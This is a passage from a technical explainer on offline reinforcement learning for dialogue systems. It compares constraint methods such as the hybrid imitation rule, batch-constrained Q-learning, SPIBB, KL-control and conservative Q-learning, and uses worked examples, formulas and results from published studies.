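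The unconstrained policy almost never chose the action the logged systems had chosen. It took closing actions at the start of a call and kept asking for information the caller had already given. Henderson and colleagues suggest that closing actions looked good because the logged systems used them only in calls that were going fairly well. Offering a flight, for example, appears in the log mostly when the caller has already supplied the cities and the date. The learner fits the action's weights to those states, then applies them to an opening state, where the caller has not yet supplied these details.

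The researchers used SARSA(λ), which updates an action's value from the rewards that followed it in the log and the estimated value of the action that the logged system took next. This backup contains no maximum, so the failure did not come from passing overestimates back through one, as happens in Q-learning. The only maximum came when the finished policy picked the highest of 74 estimates, and that was enough to ruin the policy. SARSA also estimates what an action is worth if the logged systems handle the rest of the call. The new policy handled the rest itself, quite differently, so even an accurate estimate would have applied to the wrong policy.

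### The hybrid rule

Henderson and colleagues added a second model, trained by imitation. Its output $S(s,a)$ is the probability that a system picked at random from the eight would take action $a$ in state $s$. They then asked what an action is worth if it might lead somewhere the log doesn't cover. Let $u$ be the value assigned to unobserved states, and $P_{\text{obs}}(s,a)$ the probability that the action leads to an observed one. The expected value is roughly the average of the two cases:

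$$P_{\text{obs}}(s,a)\,Q(s,a)+\big(1-P_{\text{obs}}(s,a)\big)\,u \;=\; u+P_{\text{obs}}(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-u\big)$$

To estimate $P_{\text{obs}}$, they used the chance that the pair $(s,a)$ turns up at least once among $N$ logged examples. If $P(s,a)$ is the pair's frequency, this is $1-(1-P(s,a))^N$. For a rare pair, it is close to $N\,P(s,a)$, which equals $N\,P(s)\,S(s,a)$. Substituting gives

$$u+N\,P(s)\,S(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-u\big)$$

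The policy only has to rank the actions available in one state. Both $u$ and $N\,P(s)$ are the same for all of them, so they don't affect the order, and the policy can simply choose the action with the highest

$$S(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-u\big)$$

Three invented actions show the effect of $u$. The last four columns give each action's score.

| Action | $S$ | $Q$ | $u=-1000$ | $u=0$ | $u=80$ | $u=320$ |
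|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the date | 0.6 | 100 | 660 | 60 | 12 | −132 |
| Ask for the time | 0.3 | 150 | 345 | 45 | 21 | −51 |
| Offer a flight | 0.001 | 300 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

Unconstrained learning would offer a flight because that action has the highest Q-value, even though the estimate is based on almost no data. If $u$ is very low, the differences between Q-values are negligible by comparison, and the rule picks the most probable action, as imitation would. Once $u$ rises above 50, asking for the time scores higher than confirming the date, because its higher Q-value outweighs its lower probability. But when $u$ exceeds every Q-value, all the scores are negative and a small $S$ brings a score closer to zero, so the policy prefers the rarest action. This follows from assuming that unobserved states are worth more than anything in the log, which makes it best to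 move away from logged behaviour.

The researchers tried setting $u$ either to a fixed number or to the estimated value of ending the dialogue immediately plus a negative offset. With the offset, ending the dialogue always has a Q-value above $u$, so at least one score is positive and an action worth less than $u$ can never have the highest score. A fixed $u$ does not guarantee this. In a call that is going badly, every action may be worth less than 100, the highest fixed value they tried. This may be one reason the offset generally did better in their tests.

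The derivation is weakest for common states. At the start of a call, the log may contain 50 examples of one action and 500 of another. Both actions are well observed, so the averaged formula would rank them by their Q-values. But the final rule relies on the approximation $N\,P(s,a)$, which no longer holds, and still gives the more common action ten times the weight. The policy therefore imitates the log more closely in these states than the derivation requires.

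### A small gain over imitation

The best hybrid policy scored 140.3, two points more than imitation (p < 0.001, with 10,000 simulated dialogues per policy). It departed from imitation in about one decision in four, mostly to save time. It gained 2.3 points from shorter dialogues and 0.9 from extra confirmations, but lost 1.2 because it obtained slightly fewer details. This policy was the highest-scoring of eight settings of the offset. The average across all eight was 139.4, which is still significantly above imitation, but only by about one point.

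That result also depended on how the data was annotated. In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005) found that pure imitation did best on an earlier version of the data, which had 697 dialogues from four systems. They later attributed this to that version's less accurate records of when the systems had obtained and confirmed each detail.

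Imitation was a strong competitor because it in effect took a vote among eight systems, so a mistake made by only one of them was usually outvoted. The eight systems averaged 127.1 when the researchers stopped each dialogue at the first flight offer. The researchers had to add a rule by hand to stop the learned policies' dialogues there too, because the hybrid policy never ended a call. The corpus used one label for both "hello" and "goodbye", and the policy associated that label with openings.

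In this comparison, one original system, from the company BBN, scored 148.9, beating the hybrid. Henderson and colleagues point out that BBN's speech recogniser got 79% of utterances entirely right, against an average of 66%, while the simulated callers produced errors at the average rate. More accurate recognition could explain BBN's lead, but the test can't confirm this. The score also counts details obtained and confirmed, without checking whether the caller ended up with the right flight.

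Lemon, Georgila and Henderson (2006) tested the learned policy with real people in a separate trial, reported in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*. They moved the policy to a guide to hotels, bars and restaurants by relabelling, so that the guide asked for the type of food where the policy would have asked for the destination city. Eighteen people held 180 conversations, half with the learned policy and half with a handcrafted one. Users believed they had completed 81.8% of tasks with the learned policy and 67.6% with the handcrafted one (p < 0.03). Conversations with the learned policy were also shorter, averaging 11.6 turns instead of 14.9. Users' preference ratings were about the same, at 2.67 for the learned policy and 2.75 for the handcrafted one out of 5.

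This is better evidence than a simulation, and the baseline was a serious handcrafted policy, which NJFun's trial had lacked. But part of the advantage came from the setting. When a user had trouble with a question, the learned policy could skip it, while the handcrafted one kept returning to it. Lemon and colleagues note that skipping did little harm because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so the guide could present all of them. They didn't test an imitation policy. They took the learned policy from the 2005 work, where imitation had done best in simulation. The trial therefore supports learning from logs but doesn't show that the rewards contributed anything.

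### Removing improbable actions from the choice

The hybrid rule lets a high Q-value make up for a low probability. A stricter approach excludes improbable actions altogether. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) developed this approach in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* after an experiment with a simulated hopping robot. Two copies of the same algorithm learned at the same time from the same data, but only one chose the robot's movements. The other did much worse in every trial because it could not test its overestimates.

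Their remedy, *batch-constrained Q-learning*, changes one thing in the update. When the learner takes the maximum over actions in the next state, it considers only those that the log contains in that state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal B}Q(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the log and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, from any logged state, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof requires that the log be made of unbroken sequences, as recorded conversations are, and that each action in a state always have the same result, so that one example is enough to learn it. But callers can respond differently to the same action. In the earlier example with eleven actions, the log contains every rare action five times, so this rule excludes none of them, and the learner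 still picks whichever did best by chance.

A version for choices among a fixed list of actions deals with this case. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train an imitation model $G(a\mid s)$ and keep only the actions that satisfy

$$\frac{G(a\mid s)}{\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a\mid s)}>\tau$$

The learner then chooses the remaining action with the highest Q-value. A threshold $\tau$ of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. In the eleven-action example, each rare action is 2.5% (5/200) as probable as "confirm". Any threshold of 0.025 or more removes all ten rare actions, so the system correctly chooses "confirm".

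This threshold applies to relative frequency, which doesn't measure how much data there is. A log a hundred times as long would contain 500 tries of each rare action, enough to estimate its success rate to within a few percentage points. Each action would still be 2.5% as probable as "confirm", so the rule would still remove it, even if the log showed that it worked about 90% of the time.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the threshold method on Atari video games, using 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained player. Most existing algorithms did worse than that player. The threshold method matched or beat the player's performance when the player's deliberate random moves were removed. The researchers describe the method's learning as similar to a robust form of imitation, and call merely matching the old policy "often unsatisfactory".

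### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), or SPIBB, uses counts instead of relative frequencies. It sets a minimum count for each state-action pair. If a pair appears in the log fewer times than that, the new policy must take the action in that state with the same probability as the old one. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

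Suppose the log shows that in some state the old system asked an open question 110 times (55%), asked a narrow one 84 times (42%) and transferred the caller 6 times (3%), and the minimum count is 10. If the narrow question has a higher estimated value than the open one, the new policy asks it 97% of the time. It still transfers callers 3% of the time, however good or bad the six transfers looked, because six is below the minimum count.

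With high probability, a SPIBB policy performs at most slightly worse than the old one. The possible shortfall depends on the minimum count, which must be large enough for safety and small enough to let the policy change. A second version lets the policy reduce the probability of a poorly covered action but not increase it. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), describes the first version as the one with a safety proof and the second as an empirical improvement.

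In the eleven-action example, an old policy that confirmed 80% of the time and took each of the ten rare actions 2% of the time would have a success rate of 68%. Unconstrained learning would lower this to about 60%. With a minimum count of 10, the first version of SPIBB must keep every rare action at 2%, so the policy doesn't change. The second version drops the rare actions with poor records and keeps those with good records by luck at 2% each, which raises the success rate to about 69.3%. Always confirming would give 70%.

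SPIBB needs states that recur. In the COMMUNICATOR data, where most turns happened in a state seen only once, a minimum count of 10 would leave the old policy in place almost everywhere. Developers can replace exact counts with estimates that pool similar states, but the guarantee then depends on whether those states are in fact similar. Fujimoto and colleagues left SPIBB out of their Atari comparison because the published work did not say how to implement it for Atari without exact counts.

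### Comparing both policies under the same assumptions

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, treat the same problem as a comparison of two policies in an uncertain world. They start with estimated transition probabilities and a limit on how wrong each set of them may be. Together these define a set $\Xi$ of possible models of the users. The new policy is the one that maximises its guaranteed advantage over the baseline policy $\pi_B$:

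$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;\big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big)$$

Here $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\xi$ is true. Keeping the baseline gives a difference of zero, so the maximum difference can't be negative. If the true model is in the set, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

The comparison evaluates both policies under the same model, so subtracting their values cancels the uncertainty they share. A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst case beats the baseline's best case. Suppose a new greeting is worth one point more than the old one, and both lead to the same later stage of the call. The log has so little data on that stage that its value could be 10 or −10. The new greeting is one point better in either case, but the common test rejects it because its worst case is −9 and the old greeting's best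 case is 10.

Sometimes the best policy chooses between actions at random. Suppose one change gains a point under one model and nothing under another, and a second change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average gain of half a point under both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Their practical version assumes that the model has no error for the baseline's own actions, which is reasonable if those actions produced most of the data. In tests on a simplified model of website customers and on trading stored energy, this version fell back on the baseline where data were scarce and generally did better than the alternatives.

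The guarantee requires a lot of data. For 62 states and two actions, their general formula gives an error limit of about 1 at 95% confidence when every action has been tried 100 times in every state. A limit of 1 allows half of the probability to be on the wrong next states. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10,000 tries of each action in each state. The formula is pessimistic partly because it counts all 62 states as possible next states, when a real dialogue turn has only a few.

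### Chatbots tied to a language model

When the actions are words, imitating a small log gives a poor standard of normal behaviour. Jaques and colleagues therefore used a *prior*, a language model that they had already trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Their method, *KL-control*, maximises

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[r]}{c}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$ over the conversation, divided by a constant $c$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the prior $p$. For each token $a$ in state $s$, the learner in effect receives

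$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c}+\log p(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The middle term penalises tokens that are improbable under the language model. The last term rewards the policy for spreading its choices, which helps keep it from repeating a few stock replies. If only one token remained to be chosen, the best policy would make each token's probability proportional to $p(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/c}$. With $c=2$, the value used in the study, a token with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 would need $2\ln 1000\approx 13.8$ more reward to become as likely as a token with a prior probability of 1 in 10.

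The penalty does not rule out any token with a non-zero prior probability, so a large enough estimation error can still overcome it. A threshold on prior probability would remove every token below it, whatever the token's estimated value.

The method also lowers uncertain value estimates. The researchers ran the value network five times for each estimate, each time switching off a random set of its units (a technique called *dropout*), and used the lowest result. If the results were normally distributed, the lowest would be about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the estimates that vary most between runs are lowered the most. But all five runs use the same trained weights, so they can all give similar wrong values.

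The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and let people talk to them. After filtering out profanity and invalid messages, they had 45,179 pairs of user input and chatbot reply. Users could vote replies up or down but seldom did, so the researchers computed 30 candidate rewards from the text and kept eight that tended to be higher for replies with positive votes. Two measured positive sentiment and laughter in the user's response, and two measured how similar the chatbot's reply was to the user's message. The other four rewarded the chatbot for positive sentiment, for asking questions, and for avoiding repetition within a reply and across the conversation.

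The unconstrained chatbot asked almost nothing but questions because the question reward gave a reply 0.5 for containing a question word and 0.5 for a question mark, whether or not the question made sense. With the KL penalty, the chatbot wrote plausible sentences, because long strings of question words are improbable under the prior.

Eighty people then talked to the chatbots and rated them. Each total below is the sum of five ratings, each from 1 to 7, for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. "User response" is a standardised score for the rewards that depend on what the user wrote.

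| Chatbot | Total rating | Diversity | User response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no reward training | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| KL-control, Q-learning version | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, softer maximum | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Unconstrained, with dropout minimum | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Unconstrained | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

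The constraint helped, as the KL-control chatbots together had significantly higher ratings than the other reward-trained ones (p < 0.005). The dropout minimum alone made little difference, since the gap between 8.70 and 9.38 is well within the margin of error.

People preferred the language model that had received no reward training, even though the KL-control chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users. The chatbots' ratings were lower, with the biggest loss in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the small log led the learner to repeat a narrow range of successful conversations. Starting from a better language model did not change the result. That model scored 18.59, while its best KL-control version scored 14.67. Chatbots trained on one reward at a time also fell short, and the best of them, which learned to avoid repetition, scored 15.48.

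A KL penalty limits both nonsense phrases and endless questions because it discourages every departure from the prior, whatever the reason. Better value estimates alone would not have stopped the questions.

These chatbots were recurrent networks with about 77 million parameters, so their ratings are weak evidence of how good a current language model would be. The procedure was also not entirely offline, because the researchers chose the reward weights and when to stop training by chatting with the candidate models.

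The ranking of the constraints is unsettled, because the threshold method did much better than KL-control on the Atari benchmark, the reverse of the chatbot result. KL-control's prior was a model of the behaviour policy in the Atari study and a language model trained on other text in the chatbot study. Each team also wrote its own version of the other's method. Fujimoto and colleagues call the version in the chatbot study naive, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this version lacked a component that might matter.

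### What a constraint costs

Limiting how often the new policy may depart from the old one restricts how far the success rate can rise as well as how far it can fall. Suppose the new policy departs from the old one at most 1% of the time in any state, and conversations last ten turns. At least 90% of conversations will then go exactly as they would have under the old policy, so the success rate can change by at most ten points in either direction. If the old policy succeeded 85% of the time, the limit is a sensible precaution. If it succeeded 30% of the time, the new one can't exceed 40%, even if it is clear from the log what was wrong.

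Rules that only exclude rare actions can allow much more improvement if the logged behaviour varies. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a simulated robot on data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. Their learner did far better than this noisy expert because the log contained both good and bad actions, and the rewards distinguished them. When the data came from an expert that did not act at random, plain imitation did best.

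A single rule-based dialogue system usually takes the same action every time it reaches a given state, so a policy strictly limited to logged actions has almost no choices to make. The COMMUNICATOR learner had some freedom because its logs came from eight systems, which sometimes chose different actions in the same state. Its imitation model narrowed the 74 actions to the equivalent of about four equally likely ones. A company with logs from one fixed system might gain more from trying a few sensible alternatives at random, as NJFun did, than from a better algorithm.

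Constraints also don't correct for confounding. In the earlier example of human agents and bad telephone lines, the agents confirmed details in half of all calls. Both options are common, so a threshold or a minimum count allows both, and the learner still learns never to confirm. Even imitation does slightly worse than the agents, who succeeded in 72% of calls. The agents confirmed mainly on bad lines, but a policy that imitates them without being able to detect line quality confirms in half of calls regardless of the line, and succeeds in 71.25%.

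When the prior is a language model, a policy that stays close to it may still be far from the data. Jaques and colleagues argue that tokens with a high prior probability are realistic and therefore likely to appear in the log, but realistic sentences can be missing from the log. Suppose that a customer threatens to cancel, and the company's logs contain no case in which an agent offered a refund. "I can refund your last month" is an ordinary sentence, so a language model may give it a high probability, and the KL penalty will then be small. The learner has no record of how customers react to the offer, so the offer's estimated value is a guess based on other situations. Conversely, the logs may contain thousands of uses of a product code to which the language model gives a low probability, and the penalty will discourage the policy from using it.

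Changing the form of the penalty does not remove this difficulty. A chi-squared penalty rises much more steeply than KL when a policy makes a rare action common, but it still measures rarity under whatever prior the developers supply. To protect against missing reward data, the constraint must depend on the conversations in which users' reactions were recorded, as SPIBB's counts do.

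## Lowering value estimates where data are thin

A pessimistic learner ranks actions by a lower bound, a figure that the true value probably exceeds, instead of by its best guess. It then looks for the policy with the highest lower bound. The bound is just below the best guess when data are plentiful but far below it when they are scarce, so a few lucky results are no longer enough to rank a rare action first.

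### Lower confidence bounds

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives such a bound for outcomes between 0 and 1. If an action has an average outcome of $\hat v$ over $n$ independent tries, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true value is no lower than

$$\hat v-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In the eleven-action example with $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's bound lowers the estimate for a rare action with five successes in five tries by 0.55, to 0.45. It lowers the estimate for "confirm", which succeeded in 70% of 200 tries, by 0.09, to 0.61. The learner therefore chooses "confirm", and 70% of callers succeed instead of about 60%. Hoeffding's bound is loose because it must hold for every kind of outcome between 0 and 1. An exact calculation for successes and failures gives lower bounds of 0.55 for the rare action and 0.64 for "confirm", so "confirm" still has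 the higher value.

Unlike the relative-frequency threshold of Fujimoto and colleagues, the bound also changes as the log grows. In a log a hundred times as long, a rare action that succeeded in 90% of its 500 tries has a lower bound of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for "confirm". The learner therefore switches to the rare action.

Comparing many actions requires a wider margin. A 95% lower bound can be too high one time in twenty, so among 100 actions about five bounds may exceed the true values. The learner picks the highest bound, which is more likely to be one of those five, so maximisation bias returns. The usual remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of actions, so that all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. With eleven actions, the bound for the perfect record falls to 0.27 and the bound for "confirm" to 0.58. The margin grows slowly with the number of actions, and for a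 million it is 2.4 times as wide as for one.

A short argument shows what the learner gains. Let $b_i$ be the margin for action $i$, and suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the true value $v_i$. If $k$ is the action with the highest lower bound and $j$ is the truly best action, then

$$v_k\;\ge\;\hat v_k-b_k\;\ge\;\hat v_j-b_j\;\ge\;v_j-2b_j$$

The pessimistic learner loses at most twice the margin of the best action. A learner that picks the highest estimate can lose up to $b_j+b_k$, the margin of the best action plus that of the action it picks. For all eleven estimates to lie within their margins on both sides with 95% probability, the margins must be 0.12 for "confirm" and 0.78 for a rare action. The pessimistic learner can then lose up to 25 percentage points, and the ordinary one up to 90.

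### Pessimistic value iteration

For a whole dialogue, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty at every backup. Suppose that a dialogue has at most $H$ turns and earns between 0 and 1 at each. The algorithm starts at the last turn and works backwards, computing for each turn $h$

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

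Here $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is the penalty. The algorithm clips the result to between 0 and the most that the remaining turns could earn. It then sets $\hat V_h(s)$ to the highest Q-value in the state and moves back one turn. Apart from the penalty and the clipping, this is ordinary value iteration.

Lowering value estimates at a later turn also affects choices at earlier turns, as in the example of the menu and the question. Suppose the menu's 75% success rate comes from 5,000 logged calls. Pessimistic value iteration values the menu at about 73% and the question, which leads to the state with eleven actions, at about 61%. It therefore chooses the menu, which is the better option, whereas ordinary value iteration usually chooses the question.

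The guarantee depends on one condition. With probability at least $1-\xi$, where $\xi$ is a small number that the developers choose, the penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimated backup, for every state, action and turn at once. The error here is the difference between the backup with estimated rewards and probabilities and the backup with the true ones, both using the same $\hat V_{h+1}$. When the condition holds, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

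$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The proof first shows that the learned policy does at least as well as predicted. After subtracting the penalty, the learner never overestimates a single step, so the local errors $\delta$ that make up the gap between predicted and true value are all zero or negative. The proof then shows that the predicted value can't be far below the value of the best policy. At each step of the best policy's path, the estimate may already be too low by as much as $\Gamma$, and the learner subtracts a further $\Gamma$, which gives the factor of two.

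The sum runs only over states and actions that the best policy visits, so the log needs enough examples of one good way of conducting the conversation to value it reliably. It need not cover the alternatives well, because a poorly covered alternative gets a low value and the learner avoids it. This requirement is called *single-policy coverage*. Ordinary value iteration needs *all-policy coverage*, meaning good data on every policy it might choose, because one bad estimate can lead it to choose the wrong policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states that a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if that policy is not the best one.

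The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which policies the log covers. NJFun's random choices covered many policies, including good ones. A log from a single fixed system covers only that system's policy, so the theorem guarantees little more than that the new policy will not be much worse than the old one. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on theirs by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and turns. If the log contains little data about the best policy, no algorithm can recover the missing information.

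The penalties that satisfy the condition can be enormous. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives one for tables of counts:

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\frac{C\,H\ln(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}}$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of tries at that turn, and $C$ is a constant. With $C=1$, ten turns, $\delta=0.05$ and NJFun's 62 states and two actions, an action with 100 tries gets a penalty of 10.1, but a ten-turn dialogue can earn at most 10. Every such action would therefore get a value of zero, and the learner couldn't rank them. In practice, developers have to use a much smaller penalty, and the proof then no longer applies to their policy, so the theorem supports the form of the penalty more than its size.

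The theorem also assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the recorded state and the action. This assumption fails when human agents confirm details mainly on bad lines and the recorded state doesn't include line quality. With 5,000 logged calls of each kind, the lower bound is 64% for confirming and 76% for not confirming, so the learner never confirms. That policy would succeed in 67.5% of calls, well below the supposed lower bound of 76%.

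### Conservative Q-learning

Counts are of little use when most states occur once, as in the flight-booking data, or when the state is the whole text of a conversation. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, distinguishes two ways to be pessimistic with a neural network. The developer can estimate the uncertainty and subtract it, or train the network so that its values come out low. *Conservative Q-learning*, by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does the latter. Its most common version trains the network to minimise

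$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

All three averages are over the log. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which fits each Q-value to a target $y$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value over all actions in a state, including those not in the log, and minimising it pushes the highest Q-values down. The middle term has a minus sign, so minimising the loss pushes up the Q-values of the actions that the behaviour policy took. The two pushes roughly cancel for actions that are common in the log, while rare actions are mostly pushed down. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both pushes.

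For a last decision with a table of Q-values, the minimum has a simple form:

$$Q(s,a)=\hat v(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the logged success rate and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the action's share of the log. The probability $p$ is proportional to $e^{Q}$, which gives a soft policy: actions with higher Q-values are more likely, but the highest is not always taken. The table applies the formula to the eleven actions, assuming that one rare action succeeded five times out of five and the other nine rare actions each succeeded three times out of five.

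| Action | Logged success | Share of log | Q with $\alpha=0.01$ | Q with $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 0.70 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Lucky rare action | 1.00 | 2% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Each other rare action | 0.60 | 2% | 0.57 | 0.28 |

With the weaker penalty, the lucky action still has the highest Q-value. With the stronger one, "confirm" has the highest, but its Q-value of 0.78 exceeds its true success rate of 0.70. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the *average* Q-value under the soft policy. Here that average is 0.38, and the soft policy's true success rate is 0.61. A deployed system usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its developers would expect 78% of calls to succeed, but only 70% would.

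Leaving out the middle term would guarantee a lower bound for every action, but Levine and colleagues note that this version tends to underestimate far too much. In one test with a simulated hopping robot, predictions were too low by 157 points without the middle term and by 7 with it. The guarantee for the full method requires a large enough $\alpha$ and a policy that changes slowly during training. Kumar and colleagues prove it for tables, linear functions and some neural networks, and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

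Conservative Q-learning's penalty depends on an action's share of the log, whereas a count-based bound depends on how many times the action was tried. If the lucky action had succeeded 500 times out of 500 in a log a hundred times as long, its Q-value with $\alpha=0.1$ would still be 0.55, but its Hoeffding bound would rise from 0.45 to 0.95. Kumar and colleagues show that the $\alpha$ needed for the guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, so developers can lower it for a longer log. But $\alpha$ is normally one number for the whole policy, so it can't be lower in states with ample data than in states with hardly any. Kumar and colleagues also show that a close relative of the method maximises estimated reward minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, so conservative Q-learning is partly a behaviour constraint, even though it acts on values.

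### Several networks and dropout

The other way is to subtract uncertainty, which requires a way to measure it. Developers often train an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same log, and assume that data are thin where the networks disagree. The learner can subtract a multiple of the spread in their predictions or use the lowest prediction. *Clipped double Q-learning* uses the lower prediction of two networks, and the dropout minimum of Jaques and colleagues uses the lowest from five passes through one network.

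Kumar and colleagues measured the error in such minimum values on three logs of the hopping robot. Each figure is a learned policy's predicted value minus its true value, so a positive figure is an overestimate.

| Log | Conservative Q-learning | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert players | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 |
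| Medium player | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Adding networks helped, but even with 20 the overestimates were huge. Taking the lowest prediction corrects errors on which the networks disagree, but if they all overestimate an action, the lowest prediction is also too high, and repeated backups can multiply the error. The robot also chooses from a continuous range of movements, so the learner can search for the one that all the networks overestimate most. A dialogue system that picks from a dozen prepared actions has fewer options to search, so its overestimates would probably be much smaller.

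Networks can agree and still be wrong because they share an assumption. An earlier example was the straight line that predicted 100% success with six search results from calls with one to three. Jin and colleagues provide a penalty for linear models:

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

The list $\phi$ contains the features of a state and action, the matrix $\Lambda$ summarises how much logged data covers each direction of the feature space, and $\beta$ scales the margin subtracted from each estimate. With 100 calls for each number of results and $\beta=2$, six results score 1.00 − 0.58 = 0.42 and three score 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52, so the learner sensibly stays with three. With 1,000 calls of each kind, the scores rise to 0.82 and 0.64, and the learner reads out six results. The extra calls shrink the margin but don't correct the line's estimate of 1.00 for six results.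 An ensemble of straight lines would fail in the same way. Developers could test the margin by hiding the calls with three results and predicting them from the rest, but this line would pass, since it predicts 70%.

Neural networks make less obvious assumptions about untried actions, and the members of an ensemble usually share these assumptions as well as their design and data. A further weakness of dropout is that the spread between passes depends on the trained weights and the share of units switched off, so ten times as much data would give the same spread if it led to the same weights. Kumar and colleagues observe that uncertainty estimates have generally not worked well in offline learning, which requires them to be very accurate.

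### Choosing the size of the penalty

Developers cannot read the right size of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ from the log, and it depends on how they score success. If they gave 100 points for a successful call instead of 1, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 would lower the value estimate of the lucky action in the example by at most 4.9 points. The lucky action would then beat "confirm" by 95 points to about 70.

A trial by Google researchers shows how hard the choice is with real users. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes a bot trained to talk about animals on the Google Assistant. At each step, the bot chose its next utterance from up to 30 candidates. The training data came from about 20,000 conversations in which a dozen evaluators talked to an earlier version and rated its utterances from −3 to 7. The researchers trained several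 models with and without the conservative penalty, and chose $\alpha$ by trying a range of values.

The table compares two versions of one model. Evaluators rated 200 conversations with each version on the same scale. The other columns come from a live experiment in December 2021 and January 2022 and show changes relative to a bot without reinforcement learning.

| | Evaluators' rating | Conversation length | Explicit praise | Explicit complaints |
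|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 5.17 | +30% | +32% | −18% |
| With penalty | 6.48 | +3.6% | +42% | −7% |

Evaluators clearly preferred the penalised bot, but its live conversations were hardly longer than the baseline's. Cohen and colleagues fully deployed the unpenalised bot. They note that the penalised models behaved more like the old system, which is the purpose of the penalty. In a second pair of models, which used a different network to process the conversation, the penalty made little difference to the rating (5.58 with it, 5.71 without) or the gain in length (19% with it, 23% without).

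The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised models also used a lower discount factor, 0.9 instead of 0.95. A reward ten steps away then counts for 35% of its value instead of 60%, which by itself makes a bot favour short-term rewards more. Both bots also chose from candidates that other components had already judged reasonable, so an overestimate could do less damage than in a system that writes its own text. Longer conversations are also not necessarily better. Still, the trial shows that tuning the penalty on evaluators' ratings can lead to a different choice of bot than tuning it on live conversation length.

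Developers can use a confidence bound to set the margin according to a stated chance of error, which reduces guesswork, if they can count the relevant examples in the logs. Where they can't, they can train policies with several penalties and run a small live trial, starting with the most cautious policies. Steier recommends collecting more data instead of deploying a new policy while coverage is poor.

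### When imitation does better

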